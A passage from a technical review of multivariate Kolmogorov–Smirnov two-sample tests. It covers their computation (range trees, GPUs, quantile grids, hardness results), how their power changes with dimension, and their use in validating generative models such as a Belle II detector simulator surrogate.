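| Peacock, updating counts | N^d | 4 × 10⁶ | 10³³ | 10^2588 |
| Data points only, every orthant | 2^d·N² | 1.6 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10^242 |
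| Data points only, occupied orthants | d·N² | 8 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁹ |

At a billion steps per second, Xiao's method would take a few milliseconds for two variables and about two million times the age of the universe for ten.

### Skipping the empty orthants

The method in the last row of the table avoids the factor of 2^d by tracking only the orthants that contain data. An empty orthant has a gap of zero, so it can't affect the maximum, and at most N − 1 orthants around a data point can contain other data. The program compares each data point with the dividing point one coordinate at a time and records the d signs, for example "above, below, above". Points with the same pattern of signs are in the same orthant. The program keeps a running total for each pattern that occurs, adding 1/n for a reference point and subtracting 1/m for a model output. The total furthest from zero is the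 largest gap at that dividing point.

This method takes about d·N² steps and gives the same answer as going through every orthant. It is about 100 times faster for ten variables, and for 784 variables it takes a few seconds, while going through every orthant would be impossible. With that many variables, however, the result is still uninformative because nearly every point is alone in its orthant. Image data also need a rule for ties. If a border pixel is black in every image, all the points tie in that coordinate, and orthants defined by strict inequalities are all empty.

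The patterns don't depend on which sample a point came from, so a permutation test can store them once, as N² whole numbers, and recompute only the totals after each shuffle. For N = 2,000, that is four million numbers, or 16 megabytes at four bytes each.

Skipping empty orthants saves little time when computing the Peacock statistic, because most of the time is spent on the N^d dividing points. Some methods find the largest gap without visiting every point, but the running time of every known exact method still grows as a power of N whose exponent increases with d.

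### Range trees

When N is large, N² steps are also too many. A range tree lets a program count the points in a rectangular region without checking each one. In two dimensions, it arranges the points in a binary tree by their x values. Each node covers a block of points with consecutive x values and stores their y values in order. To count the points in a lower left quadrant, the program splits the allowed range of x into a few blocks, looks up how many y values in each block are low enough, and adds the results. If there are eight points and the quadrant includes the first seven x values, the program needs only a block of four, a block of two and a single point.

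Each added variable replaces the sorted lists with another layer of trees. Puritz and colleagues give the total time to compute the exact Fasano–Franceschini statistic as proportional to N·log^(d−1) N for a fixed number of variables d. The program still makes 2^d queries at each dividing point.

Lopes and colleagues timed the two-dimensional statistic on their simulated muon tracks, using a 2.0 GHz processor. A range tree reduced the time from 11.7 seconds to 1.1 seconds with 8,192 points per sample, and from 22 minutes to 52 seconds with 131,072. Peacock's statistic took 43 hours by brute force with 8,192 points per sample and 86 minutes with a range tree.

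Range trees quickly lose their advantage over brute force as variables are added, because building and searching the trees' layers takes time. Puritz and colleagues compared the two methods on normally distributed samples of equal size.

| Variables | Sample size at which range trees become faster |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 25 |
| 3 | about 200 |
| 4 or 5 | more than 4,000 |

Their package chooses between the two methods automatically. With ten variables, log⁹ N is smaller than N only when there are more than 10¹⁵ points, even before counting the 2^d queries and the constant factors.

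*Fast multivariate empirical cumulative distribution function with connection to kernel density estimation* (Langrené and Warin, 2020) describes a related method that finds the counts for all the data points together, in any number of variables, building on work by Bentley in 1980. The method splits the points into a lower and an upper half by their last coordinate and counts within each half in the same way. It then counts, for each point in the upper half, how many points in the lower half are below it in the other coordinates. The last coordinate no longer matters for these pairs, so the remaining problem has one fewer variable. This also takes about N·log^(d−1) N steps for one orthant direction, and repeating it with the signs of some coordinates reversed gives the counts for the other directions.

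### Graphics processors

Hagen and colleagues kept the brute-force calculation for ddKS but ran it in parallel on a graphics processor. Their program stores the comparisons between all pairs of points in large arrays, called tensors, so that the processor can handle many entries at once. The running time hardly changes with sample size until the processor runs out of cores or memory. They report that comparing two samples of 10,000 points with three variables takes about one second.

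This method is exact, but it does not reduce the total amount of work, and it is limited by memory. For 10,000 points per sample and three variables, the four arrays of comparisons have 1.2 billion entries in total, or 4.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. Ten times as many points would need 480 gigabytes, unless the program processed the dividing points in batches and gave up some of the parallelism. Its formula also reserves a column for every orthant, including the empty ones, so it keeps the factor of 2^d.

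### Voxels and corners

For larger problems, Hagen and colleagues offer two approximations.

The voxel method, vdKS, rescales each variable to the range 0 to 1 and divides the space into k equal boxes, called voxels. For each voxel, it records the difference between the fractions of the two samples that fall inside. It then places a dividing point at each voxel that contains data and adds up the differences in each orthant. The running time is about 2^d·N·k, which is less than 2^d·N² only if there are fewer voxels than points. With ten divisions per axis, there are 1,000 voxels for three variables and ten billion for ten variables.

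The approximation ignores where a point lies within its voxel, so it can't detect differences smaller than a voxel, although the program can run the full ddKS inside crowded voxels. The result also depends on each variable's scale, not just on the order of the values. If one income in a table is 100 times as high as the next highest, nearly everyone else falls into the lowest tenth of the scale, and the voxels can't separate them.

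The radial method, rdKS, replaces the orthants with balls. After rescaling, it picks d + 1 corners of the unit cube, namely the origin and the d corners adjacent to it. For each corner, it sorts the points of both samples by distance from that corner and computes the ordinary KS statistic between the two sets of distances. The result is the largest of these d + 1 values. Sorting takes about (d + 1)·N·log N steps, with no factor of 2^d or N².

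rdKS changes the statistic much more than the voxels do, because it is a set of one-variable tests and can miss dependence just as tests on the separate variables can. Suppose the reference points are at (0, ½, 1), (½, 1, 0) and (1, 0, ½), and the model's outputs are at (0, 1, ½), (1, ½, 0) and (½, 0, 1), with a third of each sample at each location. All six locations are equally far from the origin, and each coordinate takes the values 0, ½ and 1 equally often in both samples. The squared distance from the corner (1, 0, 0) is the squared distance from the origin plus 1 − 2x, so its distribution is also the same in both samples, and the same holds for the other two corners. rdKS is therefore exactly zero, although the samples have no location in common and ddKS is 1/3.

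In tests with three variables, Hagen and colleagues found that the voxel method needed about as many points as ddKS on every dataset. The radial method did too, except on the earlier example comparing a diagonal with a filled cube, where it needed more than 30 points per sample instead of fewer than 20.

They also ran the radial method on the diagonal example with 1,000 variables and 100 points per sample. It took about four seconds and rejected the null hypothesis almost every time. But this example suits a method based on distance, because nearly all the points that fill the cube have a squared distance of about 333 from the origin, whereas on the diagonal it ranges from 0 to 1,000. The result shows that the calculation is feasible with 1,000 variables, but it is weak evidence that the method would detect subtler differences.

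### A grid of quantiles

Jacobs and Phillips approximate dKS by checking fewer dividing points, chosen so that the error has a known limit. They adapted the idea from methods for finding unusual regions on maps.

1. Pool the two samples and sort the points along each axis.
2. On each axis, choose k values that are evenly spaced in the sorted order. Together they form a grid with k^d corners.
3. Assign each data point to its grid cell, adding 1/n to the cell for a reference point and subtracting 1/m for a model output.
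4. Add up the cells along the first axis, then add up the results along the second, and so on. Each corner then holds the difference between the two samples' CDFs at that location.
5. Take the largest absolute value.

The earlier example with eight points, where the reference rises along one diagonal and the outputs fall along the other, needs only k = 2. The four cells contain +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. After the additions, the corner at (2, 2) holds 0.5 and the other three hold zero, so the answer is 0.5, the same value that checking all 16 combinations of coordinates gives.

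The running sums in step 4 are exact at the corners, so the only error comes from the dividing points that the grid leaves out. Langrené and Warin use the same technique for CDFs on any rectangular grid, and it takes about M + N·log N steps for M corners. Suppose both samples have n points and the best dividing point is not on the grid. With suitably placed grid values, moving this point to the nearest value on one axis crosses at most n/k points. Each crossed point changes the difference by 1/n, so the difference changes by at most 1/k for one axis and d/k for all d axes. To guarantee an error of at most ε, the program uses k = d/ε values per axis, and the total time is about d·N·log N + (d/ε)^d.

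The approximation can never be larger than dKS, because every corner is also among the locations used to compute dKS. The limit on the approximation's error is looser when the samples differ in size, because each point in the smaller sample counts for more. With 500 reference points and 10,000 outputs, the limit rises from d/k to 10.5·d/k. Using separate quantiles from each sample would avoid most of this increase.

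Jacobs and Phillips argue that reducing the error far below 1/√n is pointless, because the samples themselves vary by about that much. With 10,000 points per sample, ε is therefore 0.01, and the grid has the following sizes.

| Variables | Values per axis | Grid corners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 27 million |
| 4 | 400 | 26 billion |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10³⁰ |

With two variables the grid has only about 4n corners, so sorting takes most of the time. In their experiment with about 1.05 million points per sample, the approximation took about 0.2 seconds, whereas checking every combination of coordinates took 4.2 hours. This is a factor of about 76,000. The two methods had similar errors throughout. (Elsewhere they give a time of about 18 seconds for 700,000 points, which doesn't fit with 0.2 seconds unless it is the total for 100 trials.)

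According to the project page for the software, *dKS*, the speed does not reduce accuracy. That is true of the rate at which the error shrinks, but the error limit of 1/√n is about 0.001 at this sample size, and the gaps that arise by chance are only about twice that. The threshold should therefore come from the same approximation. A permutation test takes little computation here because the grid depends only on the pooled points, so it stays the same in every shuffle.

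### Exact answers without the full grid

Exact computation is also easier than the 4.2 hours suggests. In two dimensions, a program can find the exact maximum by moving a vertical line across the data from left to right. For every possible height y, it stores the difference between the two samples' shares of points that are left of the line and at or below y. When the line passes a reference point, the program adds 1/n to the difference at that point's height and at every height above it. For a model output, it subtracts 1/m instead. With a binary tree over the heights, the program can make each update and keep track of the largest and smallest differences in about log N steps.

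The whole calculation takes about N·log N steps, where N is the number of points in the two samples combined. For 1.05 million points per sample, that is about 44 million steps, which should take seconds. Repeating the calculation with one or both axes reversed gives the exact Peacock statistic.

Xiao's method computes Peacock's statistic in fewer than about N²·log N steps, a number that Lopes and colleagues had argued was the minimum for any program. They based this minimum on the statistic being the largest of 4N² differences. Their argument would hold if the differences were unrelated, but only N points determine them all.

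Lopes and colleagues used the same reasoning against a program by Cooke, which also sweeps through the data with binary trees and was supposed to compute Peacock's statistic quickly. The program does handle repeated points badly, so it can report a difference between a sample and itself, and it slows down when there are many repeats. But in their 12 comparisons of aligned and misaligned detectors, it gave the same distance as Peacock's method every time. With 8,192 points per sample, it took 0.17 seconds, compared with 5,259 seconds for Peacock's method with a range tree. The approach looks sound for data without ties, and processing tied points together could fix the fault.

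For more variables, Jacobs and Phillips convert the search into a known geometric problem. They replace each data point with a box that contains all the dividing points at or above it in every coordinate. The box has weight 1/n for a reference point and −1/m for a model output. The difference between the CDFs at a dividing point is the total weight of the boxes that contain it, so the task is to find the dividing point with the greatest total weight. Repeating the search with the signs of the weights reversed finds the largest difference in the other direction.

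This is the weighted depth problem. *Tight Hardness Results for Maximum Weight Rectangles* (Backurs, Dikkala and Tzamos, 2016) reports that an algorithm by Timothy Chan solves it in about N^(d/2) steps. The exponent is half that of the full grid, but it still grows with d. For ten variables and N = 2,000, this is about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, which would take about a year at a billion steps per second. The Peacock statistic would need that many steps for each of its 1,024 directions.

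### Three and four variables

Jacobs and Phillips shrink the data before applying Chan's algorithm. They divide the points into two colours so that every box with sides parallel to the axes contains nearly equal numbers of each, and then discard one colour. Repeating this reduces a sample of about 1/ε² points to little more than 1/ε, while changing each box's share of the points by at most about ε. Random selection would need far more points for the same accuracy. For d variables, Chan's algorithm takes about (1/ε)^(d/2) steps on the reduced sample, ignoring logarithmic factors. With four variables this is 1/ε², the size of the original sample.

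Approximating dKS to within about 1/√n therefore takes time proportional to n·log³ n for three variables and slightly more than n·log²¹ n for four. Both count as near-linear in theory, because any power of a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than n. But log²¹ n is so large in practice that, apart from constant factors, the four-variable method would not become faster than the simple quantile grid until there were about 10³⁰ points. Jacobs and Phillips have not implemented either method and say that neither appears simple to implement. Their experiments and timings are all for two variables. For three variables, the quantile grid is a more realistic choice, since it needs about 27 billion corners for a million points per sample, or fewer if the tester accepts a larger error.

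### Why more than four variables is hard

A near-linear algorithm for more than four variables is unlikely, because it would also give a faster solution to the maximum-weight clique problem. In that problem, every connection in a network has a weight, and the task is to choose k nodes so that the connections among them have the greatest total weight. Trying every choice takes about n^k steps for n nodes, and despite long effort, no known algorithm reduces the exponent for general weights.

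Backurs and colleagues linked the problem of finding the heaviest clique of k nodes in a graph of n nodes to that of finding the box whose points have the greatest total weight. They write the numbers of the chosen nodes as the digits of the box's coordinates, and place weighted points so that each box has the same total weight as the corresponding clique. An algorithm that found the best box in d dimensions with a running-time exponent below d would therefore also find the heaviest clique in less than n^k time.

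Jacobs and Phillips extend the result to dKS, which limits each coordinate only from above, whereas a box limits it from both sides. Since a ≤ x ≤ b is the same as x ≤ b and −x ≤ −a, adding a negated copy of each coordinate turns a box problem into a dKS problem with twice as many variables. Exact dKS in d dimensions is therefore as hard as finding the best box in d/2 dimensions, which needs a running-time exponent of about d/2.

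The second step extends the argument to approximation by replacing each of m points with about m copies, for a total of n ≈ m² points. The possible values of the statistic are still multiples of 1/m, or about 1/√n, so an approximation with error somewhat below 1/√n is enough to identify the exact answer. Approximating dKS this closely must therefore take about m^(d/2) = n^(d/4) steps. For d = 4 this is n, so near-linear time is possible. For d = 10 it is n^2.5, or 10¹⁵ steps for a million points.

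These limits are conditional, since someone could still find a better clique algorithm. They also concern the hardest datasets, so a program might do much better on ordinary data. Giannopoulos, Knauer and colleagues (2011) proved a similar limit under a different assumption in *Hardness of discrepancy computation and epsilon-net verification in high dimension*. They studied the largest difference between the numbers of red and blue points in any box, which is a form of two-sample comparison. They showed that the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to d unless the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This hypothesis states that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time.

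They proved the same for star discrepancy, which is the dKS distance between a sample and the uniform distribution on the unit cube. *Calculation of Discrepancy Measures and Applications* (2014) states that an algorithm for computing star discrepancy in about 2^d·n² steps would be a "huge breakthrough". The Fasano–Franceschini statistic and ddKS already achieve this running time because they solve an easier problem, checking only the data points. One drawback is the instability described earlier.

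## Which differences the tests detect, and how this changes with dimension

Adding variables leaves fewer points in each orthant and slows the calculation. If d independent variables are each split at the median, a point is equally likely to fall in any of the 2^d orthants. A sample of 1,000 points then has about 250 points per orthant with two variables, 31 with five, and one with ten. An orthant expected to hold one point will often hold none or two by chance, so comparing two samples' counts there gives almost no information about whether their distributions differ.

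For ten independent variables, the median is the worst place to divide the data. Dividing at the 93rd percentile of every variable puts half of the distribution in the lower orthant. The Peacock statistic and dKS include dividing points like this because they combine coordinates from different data points. Versions that divide only at data points have fewer places to choose from. The largest of the 1,024 orthants around a typical data point holds about 5% of the distribution, and the largest around any of 1,000 data points typically holds only about 29%.

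The statistic is a difference between two shares, so an orthant that holds little of either sample can't produce a large difference, however poorly the model matches the reference there.

### Gaps that grow and gaps that shrink

Some differences become easier to detect as variables are added. In the earlier example, one distribution lies along the diagonal of a cube and the other fills the cube. At a dividing point with every coordinate equal to u, the CDF is u for the diagonal and u^d for the filled cube, so the gap is

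u − u^d

The gap, u − u^d, is largest where its derivative, 1 − d·u^(d−1), is zero. The maximum gap rises from 0.25 for two variables to about 0.70 for ten, because points spread throughout the cube rarely have all ten coordinates below u.

The table gives the largest gap between the joint CDFs for this example and several others. In the middle four rows, the variables are normal with standard deviation 1 and independent unless described as correlated.

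| Difference between the distributions | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal against filled cube | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of 0.6 between every pair, against none | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Every mean shifted by 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| One mean shifted by 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| A total shift of 0.57, spread equally over all the means | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Filled cube against a cube with alternate orthants empty | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

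The third and fifth rows are the same for two variables but move in opposite directions as variables are added. Shifting every mean by 0.4 increases the distance between the two centres from 0.57 for two variables to 1.26 for ten. Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets*, avoid this by shifting each of p variables by δ/√p, which keeps the distance at δ. When the shift per variable is fixed, the problem gets easier as variables are added, so a test that loses power in such a study is doing worse than its power curve suggests.

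A larger gap doesn't guarantee more power, because the threshold also rises when the test searches more places. The gap must also occur near a dividing point that the test uses. For ten independent variables with shifted means, the best dividing point is above the 90th percentile of every variable, and almost no data points are near it. In the correlated and diagonal examples, one sample has many points whose coordinates are all high, so even a version of the test that divides only at data points finds nearly the full gap.

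### Peacock against Fasano–Franceschini

In their muon-track study, Lopes and colleagues reported p-values from 50 resamplings of the pooled data for samples from the same distribution, but only distances for comparisons between aligned and misaligned detectors. Puritz and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the Peacock and Fasano–Franceschini tests have similar power, but measuring power would require counting how often each test rejects, which Lopes and colleagues did not do.

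The p-values also look wrong. When the null hypothesis is true, p-values should average about 0.5, but these averaged 0.99 for Peacock's test and 0.98 for the Fasano–Franceschini test. Some comparisons were between a sample and itself, which always gives 1, but the others all gave at least 0.90. For one pair of samples, Peacock's test and Cooke's program both gave a distance of 0.0977, but the p-value was 0.96 from Peacock's test and 0.02 from Cooke's program. Peacock's own formula gives a p-value below 0.01. An error in the resampling seems the more likely explanation, though Lopes and colleagues interpreted the consistently high p-values as a sign of stability.

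With 1,024 tracks per sample, one comparison between an aligned and a misaligned detector gave a Peacock distance of 0.0957, the same as a comparison between two aligned samples. A single distance at this sample size therefore could not reliably reveal the misalignment. The claim that the Peacock and Fasano–Franceschini tests have similar power must rest on the simulations that Peacock, Fasano and Franceschini ran when they introduced their tests. Metchev and Grindlay describe the Fasano–Franceschini version as generally less stringent.

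### Shifts, spreads and dependence

Puritz and colleagues measured power by drawing two samples of 40 points, testing them at the 5% level, and repeating this 1,000 times for each setting. They compared the Fasano–Franceschini test with the Cramér test and DiProPerm. The Cramér test uses the straight-line distances between points. DiProPerm trains a linear classifier to separate the samples, projects the data onto the direction it finds, and compares the means.

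With two variables, the results depended on the kind of difference:

- For shifted means, all three tests had similar power, but the Fasano–Franceschini test was slightly behind.
- For different spreads, the Fasano–Franceschini and Cramér tests were almost equal.
- For normal variables that differed only in their correlation, the Fasano–Franceschini test had consistently higher power than the Cramér test.
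- For the Clayton copula, a form of dependence that is strongest among low values, it was again ahead, but no test achieved high power.

DiProPerm's rejection rate never exceeded the 5% false-positive rate when the means were equal, probably because no straight boundary separates two overlapping samples with the same centre.

Puritz and colleagues then kept the type of difference fixed and added variables. When they shifted every mean by 0.4, the Fasano–Franceschini test steadily lost power beyond five variables, while the other two tests gained power. The gap between the joint CDFs grows in this setting (third row of the table), so at least part of the loss probably comes from dividing the space only at data points. With 80 points in total and ten variables, typically no orthant at any data point contains more than about a fifth of the distribution.

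When the two samples differed in spread, the Fasano–Franceschini test performed as well as the Cramér test up to five variables and worse beyond that. The samples may also have differed in correlation. Puritz and colleagues write the second covariance matrix as the identity matrix plus 1.5, and in their example code this kind of addition changes every entry. If they did the same here, the variables in the second sample had a correlation of 0.6.

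When the distributions differed only in the dependence between variables, the Fasano–Franceschini test remained much more powerful than the Cramér test as the number of variables increased. Puritz and colleagues consider this the most important case, because testing each variable separately, with a correction for multiple tests, can detect shifts and changes in spread. They recommend the Fasano–Franceschini test as the best general-purpose choice of the three, but warn that the results may not apply to other distributions or sample sizes.

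Separate tests have another advantage when only one of many variables differs. With ten independent variables, shifting one mean by 0.4 produces a gap of 0.16 in that variable. An orthant at a data point also restricts the other nine variables, which typically leaves only about 6% of the distribution and reduces the gap to about 0.01. The Peacock statistic and dKS keep the full 0.16 because their dividing points can lie at the edge of the data in the other nine variables.

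### Six datasets and up to seven variables

In 2021, Hagen and colleagues tested ddKS on a broader set of problems. Besides the diagonal and the filled cube, they used normal distributions with different means, normals with different spreads, exponential distributions with different rates, and a version of the shifted normals with part of each sample replaced by uniform noise. For the sixth dataset, they passed photographs of people and of trucks through ResNet18, an image-recognition neural network, and kept the first few principal components of its internal features.

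For each dataset, they searched for the smallest sample size at which a permutation test reached a p-value of 0.05, and for the smallest difference that each method could detect with 50 points per sample. The other methods were the largest one-variable KS statistic, the Kullback–Leibler divergence estimated from histograms, and Hotelling's T² test, which compares only the means.

With three variables, ddKS needed a fairly small sample on every dataset, while each alternative needed a large one on at least one dataset. Hotelling's test needed very many points on the dataset with different spreads and on the diagonal dataset, where the means are equal. The one-variable KS tests also needed very many points on these two. The Kullback–Leibler divergence needed many points on every dataset except the diagonal one, where it needed fewer than any other method.

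It makes sense that ddKS detects differences in spread better than one-variable KS tests, even though these differences appear in each variable separately. If three independent normal variables all become slightly wider, the largest gap between the joint CDFs is about 2.3 times the largest gap in any one variable. One-variable KS tests are also weak at detecting changes in spread.

Hagen and colleagues repeated the sample-size search with two to seven variables. ddKS was the best method in some cases, such as different spreads, but only third in others, such as different means and the image features. For different spreads and the diagonal dataset, the number of points it needed appeared to keep growing with the number of variables.

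A shortage of well-placed data points could explain why the required sample size grows with dimension when the spreads differ, but its growth for the diagonal dataset is puzzling. The gap u − u^d rises from 0.25 for two variables to 0.62 for seven, so, judging by the one-dimensional threshold, the required sample size should fall from about 60 to about 10. Sparse orthants can't explain the discrepancy, because the best dividing points lie on the diagonal, where half of the data are.

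The search procedure may be partly responsible for this trend. With 100 shuffles, the p-value moves in steps of about 0.01 and varies from one pair of samples to the next, so a search for a p-value within 0.001 of 0.05 can end early or late by chance. Hagen and colleagues averaged ten searches for each setting and left the trend for future work. Until someone repeats the experiment using ordinary rejection rates, the result is weak evidence that ddKS gets worse at detecting this kind of dependence.

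The conclusion that ddKS can detect differences in up to at least 1,000 dimensions is based only on tests of its radial approximation on the diagonal dataset. The 95% confidence intervals there were 3.7% to 5.1% for the false-positive rate and 99.6% to 100% for power. However, unlike exact ddKS, the radial approximation doesn't count points in orthants.

### Where ddKS stopped working

The clearest failure comes from the 2020 paper in which Hagen and colleagues introduced ddKS. Half of each sample was uniform background, with every coordinate between −100 and 100. The other half formed a sphere, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, with a radius of 50 in one sample and 45 in the other. The team ran ten trials for each number of variables.

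| Number of variables | Trials in which ddKS rejected |
|---|---|
| up to 3 | all |
| 4 to 8 | some |
| 9 and 10 | none |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence was less consistent. It rejected the null hypothesis in some trials with one, three, four or five variables. With more variables its histogram became too large, and for ten the program requested 374 pebibytes (roughly 400 million gigabytes) of memory.

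These spheres are difficult to distinguish using orthants because both samples have the same centre and symmetry. Each orthant at the centre has an expected share of 1/2^d in both samples, so the shares differ only by chance. The test can detect the difference only further out, where few of the orthants at the data points are large.

The small number of shuffles made rejection even harder. Hagen and colleagues used only 20, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.048 and a single tie was enough to prevent rejection. Ties are likely when there are many variables.

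The two distributions do not become more alike as the number of variables increases. If the points fill the spheres evenly, the shares of the two samples within 45 units of the centre differ by (1 − 0.9^d)/2, which is 0.14 for three variables and 0.31 for nine. If the points lie only on the surfaces, the difference is 0.5. Over the range where ddKS failed, an ordinary KS test on distance from the centre would therefore become more powerful in the first case and stay about as powerful in the second. But the tester would have to know to test distance from the centre.

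### Does the sample size grow exponentially?

Chen and Friedman (2013), in *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, state that Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests based on the multivariate CDF need a sample size that grows exponentially with dimension. Jacobs and Phillips dispute this. As mentioned earlier, their guarantee for dKS needs a number of points proportional to

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

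For a fixed error ε, the required sample size grows only linearly with the number of variables, d. With a failure probability δ of 0.05, going from two variables to ten multiplies the required sample size by about 2.6.

The bound grows slowly because lower left orthants can select at most (n + 1)^d different subsets of n points. This limit holds because moving a dividing point changes an orthant's contents only when an edge crosses a data point. Adding up the chances of a large error over all these subsets contributes only the logarithm of their number, d·ln(n + 1), to the required sample size. A more refined argument removes the ln(n + 1) by using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points from which a family of regions can select every possible subset. For lower left orthants, that dimension is d.

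The two claims are compatible because the bound by Jacobs and Phillips concerns the accuracy of an estimate, whereas detecting a difference requires an error smaller than the gap. If the gap stays at 0.2, the required sample size grows at most about linearly with d. In the cube with alternate orthants empty, however, the gap is 1/2^d, so 1/ε² is 4^d and the required sample size grows exponentially. Even with the one-dimensional threshold, which is too low for this test, detecting that gap would take about 60 points per sample for two variables and 3.9 million for ten.

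Chen and Friedman's statement therefore holds for some differences but not in general. The linear bound also doesn't cover versions of the test that divide the space only at data points.

### Rare combinations

These tests are also weak in the tails, because the gaps there are small. Suppose that two variables in the reference are both in their top 5% for 2.5% of points. In the model's outputs, the marginals are right but these extremes are independent, so they occur together only 0.25% of the time. The gap in that corner is 0.0225. If this is the largest gap anywhere, the one-dimensional threshold doesn't fall to 0.0225 until each sample has about 7,300 points, and the threshold for two variables is higher.

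A tester who counted only the points in that corner would find about 25 in 1,000 reference points and two or three in 1,000 outputs, a convincing difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic does not detect it because it applies the same threshold everywhere, as it does in one dimension.

The Anderson–Darling statistic adjusts for this. If F and G are the two samples' joint CDFs and H is the CDF of the pooled data, it is the sum over all data points z of

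(F(z) − G(z))² / [H(z)·(1 − H(z))]

The denominator is small where H is close to 0 or 1, so gaps there get more weight. The Cramér–von Mises statistic is the same sum without the denominator.

*Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* (Rolke, 2025) compared these statistics on many pairs of distributions with two or five variables. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov version used one orthant direction and divided the space only at data points.

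| Test | Average power | Share of cases with at least 90% of the best test's power |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 53.8% | 12% |
| Cramér–von Mises | 58.1% | 26% |
| Anderson–Darling | 64.5% | 30% |

All three tests use the same CDFs at the same points, so their power differs only because of how they combine the gaps between the CDFs. Adding up the squared gaps instead of taking the largest raised average power by about four percentage points, and weighting them raised it by another six. An energy test, which uses distances between points, had even higher average power, at 82.6%. These averages depend on the mix of cases, and they don't measure how much power Peacock's other orthant directions would have added.

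### Differences that do not follow the axes

Hagen and colleagues state at the start of their 2021 paper that they assume the coordinate axes suit the data. The table of gaps shows how much less sensitive the test is when they don't. A shift of 0.57 along one axis produces a gap of 0.22 in dKS for any number of variables. If the same shift runs diagonally through ten variables, the gap is 0.13, and detecting it takes roughly three times as many points. A higher threshold would increase that number further.

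Narrow diagonal features are harder to detect than broad shifts. One of Rolke's cases compares points spread uniformly over a square with a sample that has extra points on the diagonal. If the extra points make up 10% of the second sample, the largest gap in any quadrant is 0.025, because no quadrant can contain much of the diagonal without also containing much of the square. A KS test on x − y would need about a quarter as many points, because the extra points all have the value zero, which makes the gap 0.05.

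Rolke also includes diagonal stripes in Dalitz plots, which physicists use to study how a particle decays into three others. A narrow stripe can represent a short-lived intermediate particle, so leaving one out could be a serious error in a simulator.

A tester who suspects a difference along a particular direction can add that direction as an extra variable, for example by testing x, y and x − y together. The Peacock statistic and dKS then include the one-variable comparison along that direction. The benefit is less certain for versions that divide the space only at data points, because each new variable also splits the data into smaller orthants.

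## Testing a generative model's outputs against a reference

A tester can reduce these weaknesses by choosing the reference, variables and sample sizes to suit the model's purpose. For example, a physics group might want to know whether a fast network it has trained is accurate enough to replace a slow simulator. Both produce an energy and an arrival time for each particle.

### One check from start to finish

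The reference sample should come from new simulator runs or, if the reference is real data, from records that the developers kept out of training. Diefenbacher and colleagues assume held-out data for every test in their review. A model that had only memorised its training data would score very well against that data. Held-out data also become less useful with repeated use. If developers compare twenty versions of a model with one reference sample and keep the closest, that version may be closest partly by luck, so the final test needs a fresh sample.

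The variables should matter for the intended use and have a natural order, as energy and time do. A product code doesn't qualify, because renumbering the products would change the statistic. If the data include a categorical variable like this, the tester can compare the ordered variables separately within each category.

The sample size depends on the smallest gap that would matter. Suppose the group can tolerate quadrant shares that are wrong by less than five percentage points. At the 5% significance level, Peacock's formula gives a threshold of 0.080 with 1,000 points per sample, which is too high to reliably detect a gap of 0.05. With 5,000 points per sample, the threshold falls to 0.037, and a true gap of 0.05 in any quadrant has at least about a 90% chance of producing a test statistic above it.

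Suppose the Peacock statistic is 0.056 with 5,000 points per sample, and none of 999 shuffles gives a value that large, so p = 0.001. The largest gap between the samples' shares occurs at the median energy and median time.

| Quadrant | Simulator | Network | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| low energy, early | 35.3% | 29.7% | −5.6 |
| low energy, late | 14.7% | 20.2% | +5.5 |
| high energy, early | 14.8% | 20.4% | +5.6 |
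| high energy, late | 35.2% | 29.7% | −5.5 |

Low-energy particles make up 50.0% of the simulator's sample and 49.9% of the network's, and early particles make up 50.1% of both. The network therefore matches the simulator on each variable separately at this point, but it links energy and time too weakly. If the network's energies were too high, both low-energy quadrants would have too few points.

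The search covered 400 million differences and kept the largest, so 5.6 points probably overstates the error in that quadrant. To measure the error without this bias, the group can fix the quadrant and draw new samples. If the new shares are 35.0% and 30.1%, the difference is 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.1 to 6.7.

A quadrant that holds a third of the data locates a model's error only roughly. In *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025) located errors more finely by training a classifier to separate a model's outputs from the reference data and giving each point a score. They plotted the 1% of outputs that scored as most suspicious. For a poorly trained model with four variables, these plots showed that the model poorly reproduced the tails of the distribution and the correlations there.

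### Photons in the Belle II detector

Belle II is an experiment at a particle collider in Japan. Sixteen quartz bars surround the collision point, and fast charged particles emit Cherenkov light as they cross a bar. The photons bounce along the bar to sensors at one end, which record each photon's position (x and y) and arrival time (t). The sensors detect about 15 to 30 photons per particle, and physicists use the pattern to identify the particle. The main difficulty is telling kaons from pions.

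Geant4, the standard simulation program, follows every photon from one reflection to the next, which takes more computing time than any other part of the detector simulation. *Fast Simulation and Validation of the Time of Propagation Detector* (Haide, 2021) explores replacing this step with a neural network that predicts x, y and t from a photon's starting position and direction. Its main measure of agreement is the version of ddKS that averages D₁ and D₂.

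To find out how close the network needed to be, Haide first compared Geant4 samples with each other. The distance between two samples from the same starting point and direction was 0.42 with five photons per sample and 0.31 with ten. Haide then changed the direction by less than one degree, still using five photons per sample. One new direction gave an average distance of 0.81, but another, further from the original, gave only 0.41. Small distances tended to occur in bands that followed the number of reflections. Haide concluded that no single tolerance would suit the whole detector.

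Haide also tried ddKS on the detector's actual task, comparing each particle's photons with those from 1,000 simulated kaons and 1,000 simulated pions and choosing the type with the smaller distance. This worked better than the experiment's usual likelihood method at a momentum of 0.4 GeV and slightly worse at 3.0 GeV. A replacement for Geant4 should lead to the same identifications, so comparing them provides a second check that is closer to how physicists use the data.

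The network was a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to turn random numbers and a set of starting conditions into new data. Haide simulated a million photons and kept about 3,700 that were detected after reflecting at most once. The average ddKS between the network's outputs and Geant4's was 0.13 on validation data with 100 photons per sample.

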